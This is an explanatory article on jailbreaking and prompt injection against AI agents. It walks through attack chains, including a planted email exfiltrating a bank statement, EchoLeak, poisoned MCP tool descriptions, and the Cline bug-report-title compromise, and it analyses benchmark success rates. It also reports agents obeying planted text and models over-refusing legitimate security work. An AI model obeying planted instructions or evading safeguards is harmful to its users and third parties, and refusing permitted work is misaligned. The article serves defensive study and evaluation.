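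Part of that difference arises because the expert's 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour attack required finding a new method. The next person to use that new jailbreak could need only minutes unless the company has fixed it. How quickly a company notices and fixes a published jailbreak may therefore matter as much as how long the jailbreak first took to find.

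Protection is also very uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI said that one model took around 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but around 10 minutes for other kinds of harm, because companies had focused on a narrow set of requests. AISI sometimes got answers to malicious requests without any jailbreak. Safeguards also don't automatically improve as models become more capable. AISI found that models' scores on a science test explained about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack ($R^2 = 0.097$).

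Attackers have improved too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its experts later broke the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, their jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including when the model acted as an agent over many turns.

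Astra has held up better so far. Four outside firms attacked it before release, with more information about the safeguards than a customer would have, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's threshold for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), and the company added countermeasures. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

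### What a jailbroken agent adds

A jailbroken chatbot produces text, so a user who gets instructions for writing malware must still follow them, notice the mistakes and fix them. A jailbroken coding agent writes the program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Sharma and colleagues worried about non-experts who could not tell a wrong answer from a right one, but a coding agent can often check its answer by running the program. Being able to test the output this way matters less for physical weapons, because much of the work happens in a laboratory.

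Companies now test how often models refuse malicious work as agents. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model from October. In coding tests, it refused 84.3% of malicious requests, up from 66.6% for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. These requests included creating malware and building software to monitor people without their consent. In tests where the model operated a computer, refusals of tasks such as surveillance and unauthorised data collection rose from 58.9% to about 82.6%.

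Roughly one malicious task in six therefore got past the model's own refusals. In a separate test of harmful requests in conversation, Haiku 5.5 gave a harmless response 99.71% of the time. The requests differed, and the conversation test used a system prompt much like the one in Anthropic's app, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of giving a model tools. But a very good score in conversation doesn't replace a test of the agent. One likely reason for the lower scores is that malicious code and legitimate security work look alike. Claude Sonnet 5 shows the same difficulty. Anthropic found it much more reliable than Sonnet 4.6 at refusing malicious coding requests, but also more likely to refuse legitimate ones.

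These percentages come from testing the model without most of the extra safeguards Anthropic runs in its products, so customers should find the products harder to misuse. They also don't measure how much the agent could accomplish once it complied. Haiku 5.5 refused malicious computer tasks more often than the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. But in a test of multi-stage cyberattacks with safeguards off, an early version of Haiku completed 3.3% of the challenges, while Opus completed 67.6%, so a single malicious task that Opus fails to refuse could do far more damage than one that Haiku fails to refuse.

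A good test of a jailbroken agent therefore measures what the agent completes. OpenAI tests jailbreaks on ExploitBench, where a model must turn known browser flaws into working attacks, and checks how far the agent gets. None of the previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks produced a qualifying attack when Astra's safeguards were on. This method also captures the loss of ability that Cunningham and colleagues measured, since an agent that accepts a malicious task but is no longer able to complete it does little harm.

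### Why the user's approval is no protection

Approval steps ask the user whether to go ahead, and a user who has just jailbroken the assistant will say yes. Suppose the email assistant shows each fraudulent message to its user before sending it. This is a Level 1 control, the strictest on the five-level scale, but it would only slow the fraud against the pensioners a little, until the user found a way to automate the approvals. User-set spending caps, which protect users from the assistant's mistakes, likewise don't protect other people from the user.

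Reducing an agent's agency therefore restricts a hostile user in a way that reducing its autonomy does not. If the developer adds approval steps, the user keeps all the assistant's powers, but if the developer removes the payment tool or allows the assistant to write only to people who have written first, the user can't make it send payments or contact strangers, however cleverly they phrase the request.

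Limits against jailbreaking must come from the developer or the business that runs the product, and the user must not be able to get around them. If the system prompt sets a limit of fifty emails a day, the user may be able to persuade the model to ignore it. A counter in the mail software enforces the limit whatever the user persuades the model to do. It also blocks an honest user who wants to send sixty wedding invitations in a day, so the business has to decide how many such users it is willing to inconvenience.

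Developers can't impose these limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. AISI points out that users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and turn off any classifiers, and that the company that made the model can't repair it afterwards. The attacker then has the developer's control over the model, and the only limits left come from outside services the agent has to use, such as a bank's fraud checks or a mail provider's spam filter.

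## Prompt injection: when the content is the attacker

In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who writes something the model will read, and the victim is usually the user. This makes approval steps more useful than against jailbreaking, because the user has good reason to refuse an action prompted by the attacker's text, as long as the approval request shows what the assistant is about to do.

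Training the model to refuse harmful requests is less useful against prompt injection than against jailbreaking. Jailbreakers mostly want things the model should never provide, such as malware, but an attacker who plants an instruction may want something as ordinary as forwarding a document, which the assistant would rightly do if the user had asked.

The attacker doesn't need the user's password, because the assistant can already read the mailbox and send from it. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that acts with one party's authority and is tricked into misusing it by someone with less authority. The mail server receives a valid request from the user's own account, so its access checks don't stop the attack.

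### From translation prompts to hijacked assistants

The name "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, when Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, discussed examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate some text into French. The text contained an instruction to write something else, and GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks.

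Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A carelessly written program builds a database command by combining its own text with whatever a user types, so someone who types part of a command can make the database delete its records. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but said in April 2023 that it looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with their architecture at the time.

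The first targets were simple bots. Three days after Willison's post, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and people soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president. These attackers typed their instructions directly to the bot.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in content the system reads instead of talking to it. They tested it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose sidebar could read whatever page the user had open. Text on the page influenced the model even when the user couldn't see it. They also found that an attacker might only need to state a goal, because the model could work out the details of the attack. They warned that an assistant able to read and send email could spread planted text from one mailbox to the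 next, like a computer worm.

People often used "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, so Willison (2024) wrote a post to separate the two. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes the post's distinction, in which jailbreaking is an attempt to defeat the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection is an attack on an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text. One attack can do both. To get a coding agent to write malware, planted text has to override the user's wishes and get past the model's training.

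### One attack, step by step

Suppose an attacker wants a user's bank statement. They send the user an email that looks like a notice from the power company and includes a request to send the latest statement to an outside address. Later the user asks the email assistant to pay this week's electricity bill. The table shows each step of the attack from there and where something could stop it.

| Step | What happens | What could stop the attack |
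|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker's email arrives in the inbox | A spam filter |
| 2 | The assistant searches for electricity bills and finds this email as well as the real bill | A search limited to the power company's verified address |
| 3 | The software adds both emails to the context window | A classifier that looks for planted instructions |
| 4 | The model treats the request as part of paying the bill | Training to ignore such requests in tool results |
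| 5 | The model calls the mail tool to find the bank statement | A rule that keeps bank documents out of bill-paying tasks |
| 6 | The model calls the mail tool to send the statement to the attacker | A block on new recipients, or an approval request that shows the recipient and the attachment |
| 7 | The software sends the email | A short delay in which the user can cancel |

The protections at steps 3 and 4 work only if the classifier or the model recognises the text as an attack. The protections from step 5 onwards depend on what the assistant is about to do, so they can work even after the attacker has misled the model.

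An approval step also has to cover the right action. The Level 4 assistant described earlier asks before making payments over €100, but the harmful action here is an email. The assistant might then pay the real bill correctly, and the user would see only a finished task.

### Where attackers plant text, and what they want

An attacker can plant text on a web page and wait for an agent to load it, perhaps after pushing the page up the search results. Attackers can also target a particular victim by sending the text in an email or shared document. In a code repository, where programmers store and discuss their projects, the text can be in the code itself or in a bug report from a stranger.

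Tool descriptions are a less obvious channel. The software puts them in the context window whenever the tool is connected, so a malicious description can affect an agent that never uses the tool. If an assistant saves planted text to memory, the text can return in a later session, even after the user has deleted the original email. Agents can also pass planted text to each other in messages or through shared memory.

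Inspecting the content before the agent reads it won't reliably protect the user. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on prompt injection and found that the attacks in 27 of them concealed or disguised the planted text. Greshake and colleagues had earlier hidden an instruction in an image.

Attackers' goals fall roughly into four groups: data theft, unwanted actions such as payments, sabotage, and biased judgment. In 30 of the 37 papers, the goal was to change what the system did or concluded. Seven of these covered attacks that tampered with scores or rankings, for example to get a better grade from an automated reviewer. The main goal was to extract data in only four papers and to make a system unusable in two. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, and criminals may have other priorities.

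An attacker can exfiltrate data through an action the user requested. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to fix a program and email a report to a teammate. Text planted in a log file makes the agent include passwords in the report. Checking the recipient wouldn't catch the problem, because the user did ask the agent to email that person.

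Attackers can also publish malicious tools. These don't necessarily involve prompt injection, because hidden code in a tool can steal a password when it runs, without misleading the model. In the ClawHavoc campaign, attackers planted hundreds of skills for the OpenClaw agent that posed as useful add-ons and could steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

### Text that commands and text that misleads

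Qu and colleagues distinguish two ways that untrusted text can mislead an agent. In attribution confusion, the agent mistakes an instruction in the text for one from the user. In judgment manipulation, the text influences a decision that the agent has to base on what it reads, without containing any instruction.

They define resistance to judgment manipulation mathematically. Let $q$ be the user's request, $d$ the untrusted material the agent must read, and $J(q,d)$ the agent's decision. An attacker adds some text $\delta$ that doesn't change the correct answer, and $d \oplus \delta$ is the material with that addition. The agent has what they call judgment integrity if, for every such $\delta$,

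$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d).$$

So adding irrelevant text should never change the decision.

For example, a user might ask a shopping agent to find the quietest kettle under €50, and the agent might read a review by someone paid to promote Brand A. If the review includes a line telling AI agents to buy Brand A and the agent obeys, that is attribution confusion. A better agent could ignore the line and still use the rest of the review.

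The review might give no orders but call Brand A every expert's favourite. That praise doesn't make the kettle any quieter, so it shouldn't affect the agent's choice. If it does, the reviewer has manipulated the agent's judgment, a case the definition covers well.

A false fact is harder to handle. Suppose the reviewer lies about having measured Brand A as the quietest kettle. The lie doesn't change which kettle is quietest, so by the equation the agent should choose as if it had never read the claim. But an honest reviewer could write the same sentence about a kettle that was the quietest, and the agent should use that claim. The agent can't tell the two cases apart from the sentence alone, so it needs other evidence, such as independent measurements or a reason to trust the reviewer. The definition refers to the answer a correct reasoner would give, but doesn't specify whether that reasoner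 knows the claim is false.

Judgment manipulation is also difficult to block with permission checks. The user told the agent to read reviews, choose a kettle and buy it, and it did all three. Qu and colleagues point out that a paper-reviewing agent can likewise give an undeserved good review without making any unauthorised tool call. The forged €90 electricity bill discussed earlier also needs no hidden command, because the user has already told the assistant to pay bills.

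### Documented cases

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can search a company's emails, files and chats. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the security company Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that an outsider only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email and follow the instructions in it to put private information into a web address. The employee's browser would then load that address automatically, sending the information to the attacker.

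Microsoft had several protections, including a classifier for planted instructions and a filter that removed outside links, but Aim Labs got past all of them. The classifier missed the email partly because the text read like ordinary instructions to an employee. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that, according to Microsoft, nobody had exploited it in the wild. Customers didn't have to do anything to receive the fix.

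EchoLeak shows that prompt injection can leak data even when an assistant has little autonomy. Feng and colleagues use Microsoft Copilot as an example of Level 1, where the user directs the work, and in this attack Copilot only answered an employee's question. An approval step for sending emails wouldn't have prevented the leak, which happened because private data and a stranger's email were in the same context window and displaying the answer could send data out.

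Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) demonstrated an attack in which the user was asked for approval but wasn't shown enough information. Invariant Labs, an agent-security company, built a tool for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The tool appeared only to add two numbers, but its description also contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents to the tool. In the test, Cursor, a popular coding agent, followed these instructions. It asked the user to confirm the tool call first, but the confirmation window hid the stolen data.

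In a second test, the malicious tool's description changed how Cursor used a separate, trustworthy email tool, so that every message went to the attacker regardless of the recipient the user had named. Checking a tool once isn't enough, since its maker can change the description after the user has approved it. No customers lost data in these demonstrations. Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full descriptions, fixing each tool to a known version and limiting how data moves between tools. Every company that builds an agent would have to act on these measures, so one company's patch couldn't solve the whole problem.

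In the third case, an intruder did reach the public. In December 2025 the makers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up a Claude-based agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the sorting agent could run commands on the machine that processed it. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", which is the ability to run commands.

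The sorting agent's official permissions let it read the project's code but not change it. However, it shared temporary storage with the automated process that published new versions of Cline each night. An attacker could plant an instruction in the title of a bug report, get the agent to run code, and use the shared storage to reach Cline's publishing credentials. A list of the agent's tools and permissions would have missed this route and understated the agent's agency.

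In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan describes reporting the flaw privately on 1 January and getting no useful reply to several further messages. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the sorting agent within half an hour. But while replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the still-valid credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads.

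The damage was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software. Cline says that nobody took user data or delivered malicious code. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) traced the intrusion to a bug report from 28 January, almost two weeks before Khan's publication. The unknown person behind it had apparently found Khan's public test copy of the project, and was probably hunting for bugs rather than trying to hurt Cline's users. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the intruder stole the credential.

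Cline has since stopped using shared storage in its publishing process and replaced its long-lived npm publishing credentials. Any future automation of this kind will have read access but won't be able to run commands. These changes limit what an agent can reach, so they should help even if someone misleads the next one. Human approval might also have stopped the attack, but the sorting agent was meant to run unsupervised.

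A July 2026 case shows that an attacker can turn an agent into a confused deputy without planting any text. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the company Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waits for the user to click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check that the click was real. Another browser extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. The direct remedy is to verify the click, and training the model to distrust web pages would not help. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity by default and critical when the user had turned on "Act without asking", because this extra autonomy meant Claude would read the material silently.

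### How common attacks are in the wild

EchoLeak, the poisoned tool description and the faked click were all demonstrations by security researchers. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral call that attack the first "real-world" one of its type, meaning that it worked on a commercial product, not that criminals used it. Only the fourth case, the attack on Cline, is known to have happened outside a researcher's test, and even that was probably the work of a bug hunter.

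The broadest evidence on planted text comes from a search of the public web that Google published in April 2026. Its researchers used Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. They searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, used a Gemini model to classify the intent of each suspicious passage, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often because they came from articles about prompt injection.

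Many of the real instructions were harmless too. Some were pranks that changed an assistant's tone, and others asked for useful context in summaries. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. Some site owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finished loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete the files on a user's computer, but these were crude and unlikely to work. It saw little sign that attackers were using the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

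The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate it would triple in a year, though three months is too short a period to establish a trend. Google searched for familiar phrases, which finds crude attacks more easily than careful ones. The archive it searched leaves out most social media, as well as private email, where attackers can choose their victims. The study also counted planted instructions, not agents that obeyed them.

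Other companies have found similar text on live websites. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security) describes examples from the security company Forcepoint, which published its report in the same week as Google. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by July another security company, Zscaler, had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments, which an agent without a payment tool could not do.

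Criminals have also moved beyond discussing prompt injection in theory and now sell tools and services for it on closed forums monitored by the security company Proofpoint, according to *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) puts the starting price of a subscription at about $150 a month. The adverts don't prove that the tools work. But if the tools do work, attackers will no longer need the skill that Aim Labs needed to find EchoLeak, and the crude attempts in Google's sample will be a poor guide to future attacks on agents.

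## How often injection succeeds, and what the figures mean

Google's search counted the planted instructions on web pages, but not how many agents obeyed them. Testers can measure how often agents obey by planting instructions in an artificial task and checking what the agent does. AI companies now publish such results with most major models, and the figures can look contradictory. For Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, they range from 0% to 32.5%, depending on the task, the safeguards and what the testers counted.

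### What a success rate counts

Each test scenario has a user's request, a place where the attacker can plant text, and a harmful action the attacker wants. For example, the user might ask the email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, while the attacker controls one newsletter and wants the assistant to forward a contract. Testers make many attempts at each scenario with different planted text, and they can report the results in several ways:

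- The attempt rate is the share of all attempts that succeed.
- The scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.
- The rate within $k$ attempts is the chance that an attacker who gets $k$ tries at a scenario succeeds at least once, averaged over the scenarios.

Suppose testers make 100 attempts at each of ten scenarios, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, so the attempt rate is 2%. If all 20 successes come from the newsletter scenario, the scenario rate is 10%, and the developer has one serious weakness to fix. If every scenario produces two successes, the scenario rate is 100%, and a patient attacker could hijack the assistant during any of the ten tasks.

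The rates also depend on the type of attack and whether safeguards are on. Some tests use a fixed set of attacks, which are easy to run and repeat on the next model. Others use an adaptive attacker, who revises the planted text after seeing how the agent responds. Testers can switch safeguards off to measure the model alone, or leave them on to measure something closer to what customers use.

### The public competition

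Many of the published figures go back to a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, first held in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. AISI and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, helped design the 41 scenarios.

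In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One of the emails looks like marketing but was written by an attacker, who wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the assistant took the harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. Software checked the action, and a language model judged the answer.

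Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts, and beat every model at least once. Attempts succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%), though attackers still beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (35%). Successes against each model came at a fairly steady pace throughout. This could mean that participants kept finding new weaknesses, but they may also have reused old ones, since the organisers removed only exact duplicates.

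The attackers had an easier job than they would in real life because they could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action would count as a success. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to attacks within a single turn.

In one respect, though, the rates are too low. Most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent's answer concealed it, but a user whose assistant sends money to a stranger loses the money even if the assistant reports it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of cases, nearly twice its official rate.

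More capable models weren't reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attempt rate and score on a difficult science test was weak ($r = -0.31$) and could easily have arisen by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but their attempt rates were 8.5% and 4.8%, respectively. Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

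When 2,679 successful attacks were rerun on all the models, those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model only with attacks collected from weaker ones will therefore underestimate how vulnerable it is.

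### Claude Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan and its partners then built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, choosing attacks that tended to work on more than one model. Anthropic reports the results in its system card for Claude Opus 5. The company tested its own models without extra safeguards, but it tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts.

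| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Attackers succeeded on a single attempt 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker therefore had a better chance with one attempt against Sol than with 15 against Opus 5.

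### Why 15 attempts are not 15 times as dangerous

If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of succeeding, and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For Opus 5, with $p = 0.002$ and $k = 15$, this gives about 3.0%, and the measured rate was 2.0%. For Sol, with $p = 0.031$ and the same $k$, it gives about 38%, and the measured rate was 20.0%.

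The measured rates are lower because some scenarios are much easier to break than others, and extra attempts at a nearly impossible one add almost nothing. Suppose attackers succeed against Sol 15.5% of the time in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest. The success rate per attempt would still be 3.1%, but the rate within 15 attempts would be about 18%, close to the measured figure. The real pattern is surely less simple, but any unevenness between scenarios lowers the rate over repeated attempts.

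The gap for Opus 5 is less certain because 0.2% is rounded. If the true rate were 0.15%, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 2.2% of the time, barely more than the measured 2.0%.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figures would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Some targets evidently withstood 100 strong attacks, though most did not.

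Opus 4.5 has an attempt rate of 4.7% on that benchmark and 0.5% in the public competition. The choice of attacks probably explains most of the difference, since the competition figure includes all failed attempts, including those by beginners. Gray Swan's newer benchmark also consists of selected attacks, so Opus 5's 0.2% there is a bigger improvement over Opus 4.5's 0.5% in the competition than it appears.

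### Attackers who adapt

A model can do well against a fixed set of attacks and still be easy to hijack with a new one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaking and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defence. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

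In some of the attacks, a program wrote planted text, scored how well each version worked, and used the results to write better versions. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human attackers, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

Two of the defences were designed to keep the model's attention on the user's request. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, for instance with special symbols, so that the model can tell it apart from the request. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. Nasr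 and colleagues also tested four separate programs for detecting attacks. Attackers evaded three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

These percentages don't predict how many real attacks would succeed. To find out whether a defence could be broken at all, Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, in the detector tests, let them see how confident the detector was about each attempt. The researchers accept that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which would include most of what Google found on the web. But their results show that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is very weak evidence of protection against a determined attacker.

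They don't conclude that training is useless either. In earlier research on image recognition, models became more robust when the attacker kept producing new attacks during training. OpenAI trains against its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in roughly this way.

### Adaptive tests of Opus 5

Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues' work as a reason not to rely on fixed attacks. It tested Opus 5 in three further settings. For coding and computer use (operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard), it used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, with 200 attempts per scenario. For browsing, it used attacks from professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario. The figures below are for Opus 5 with "thinking" on, meaning the model reasons in writing before it acts.

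| Setting | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards in the coding and computer-use tests were probes, which look for planted instructions in tool results. The browsing test used auto mode, which also checks the agent's actions.

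Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in almost the same share of attempts in coding and computer use, but they broke very different shares of scenarios. In coding, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, spread over 13 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, attackers would have broken about 27 scenarios. In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successes came in a single scenario. The 3.70% average for browsing describes hardly any scenario well, because attackers succeeded in about 43% of attempts at the 11 scenarios that broke and in none at the other 118.

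The coding figure may also be somewhat too low for an attacker who can practise on Opus 5, because Shade learned to attack these scenarios using earlier models and Anthropic then applied what Shade had learned to Opus 5. But Shade could practise on the test scenarios themselves, while a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly what the agent is doing and risks detection with every attempt.

Opus 5 is harder to hijack than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. With thinking on and no safeguards, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of coding attempts and 31.5% of browsing attempts. The browsing attacks succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios against Opus 4.8, compared with 11 against Opus 5.

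A good result in one setting doesn't guarantee one in another. Claude Mythos 5 had an attempt rate of 0.45% in coding but 29.7% in browsing. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, showed a similar gap in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that attackers never succeeded against it in coding, but in computer use they succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. With safeguards on, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%.

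Thinking doesn't have a consistent effect. It reduced the attempt rate for Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in browsing. A customer who wants to know whether an email assistant is safe therefore needs a test of that assistant, with the settings and tools it will use, rather than coding results.

### What no successes in 129 scenarios can establish

No attack got past Opus 5 in the browsing test when auto mode was on. This is a very good result, but a test of 129 scenarios can't rule out a small risk. Suppose attackers could break a share $q$ of all scenarios of this kind, and the 129 were a random sample. The chance of finding no breakable scenario would be

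$$(1-q)^{129}.$$

The test would still find nothing about 27% of the time if $q$ were 1%, and 5% of the time if $q$ were 2.3%. Since 5% is the usual cut-off for ruling a value out, the result is compatible with attackers being able to break roughly one such scenario in 43.

The true uncertainty is larger, because Anthropic selected the scenarios and a real attacker can look for a situation the testers didn't think of. The attackers also had only ten attempts at each scenario. In the coding test, where they had 200 attempts, attacks still succeeded in four scenarios with safeguards on, although those safeguards were weaker than auto mode.

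The evidence that safeguards help is much stronger than the evidence for any exact remaining rate. Against Opus 4.8, attackers broke 81 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards. With auto mode on, they broke one, and one of their 1,290 attempts succeeded. For Mythos 5, the number of broken scenarios fell from 71 to none. Anthropic always runs at least the probes on Claude Cowork, the product in this test, so customers never use it without any safeguards. The 3.70% for Opus 5 was measured without safeguards and therefore overstates the risk to customers from these particular attacks.

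### A small rate over a million exposures

The number of people affected by a success rate of 0.2% per attempt depends on how often agents encounter attacks as strong as the benchmark's. Suppose a company's email assistants read a billion emails a month. If one email in a thousand contained such an attack, about 2,000 of the million attacks would succeed. If only one in a million did, about two of the thousand attacks would succeed.

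Nobody has good figures for how common strong attacks are in private email. Google's results suggest that they are rare on the public web, so multiplying a benchmark's attack success rate by the number of pages or emails that agents read would greatly exaggerate the danger today. Safeguards would also stop some of the attacks that get past the model.

But the calculation also assumes that attackers send average attacks. A rate of 0.2% could mean that every attack works one time in 500, or that one attack in 500 works every time and the others never do. If an attacker picked a text at random and sent it to a million inboxes, both patterns would produce 2,000 victims on average. Under the second pattern, though, an attacker who already knew which text worked could succeed against nearly everyone.

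Real attacks fall somewhere between these extremes. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, those on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. An attack that has worked once is therefore far more dangerous than the average rate implies, until the company finds it and improves the model or its safeguards.

### Why figures from different companies can't be ranked

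OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is its most robust model to date against prompt injection. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18.

Astra's 0.21% and Opus 5's 0.2% come from different tests. OpenAI attacked Astra with GPT-Red, the same automated attacker it uses in training, so Astra had probably learned to resist similar attacks. The Opus 5 figure comes from attacks that people wrote in a public competition.

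OpenAI reported that attackers on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol. Anthropic reported 20.0% for Sol, also on a Gray Swan benchmark and within 15 attempts. The most likely reason for the difference is that the companies used different attacks. Anthropic used 1,130 from the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI used 1,810 from the first quarter and April. If the choice of attacks can change one model's score by seven percentage points, it makes little sense to compare Astra's 8.5% with the 2.0% for Opus 5.

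OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, whereas Anthropic tested its own models with its extra safeguards off. OpenAI's result is therefore closer to what a customer would experience, while Anthropic's is a better measure of the model itself. If OpenAI tested Sol without safeguards, the safeguards would also account for some of Astra's improvement over Sol.

Even a single table can contain unfair comparisons. Anthropic warns that its result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable with the others, because that model was included in the competition that supplied the attacks, and people wrote some of them specifically to beat it. Gray Swan also gives each participating company the attacks on its own models, so a company could train its next model on attacks much like those in the benchmark, which could bias the comparison in that model's favor.

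The most reliable comparisons are between models that the same company tested in the same way, such as Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Very large gaps between different companies' models may still be informative. In Anthropic's table, Sol's rate is ten times that of Opus 5. A difference in safeguards is unlikely to explain this gap, because any safeguards on OpenAI's public service would have lowered Sol's rate.

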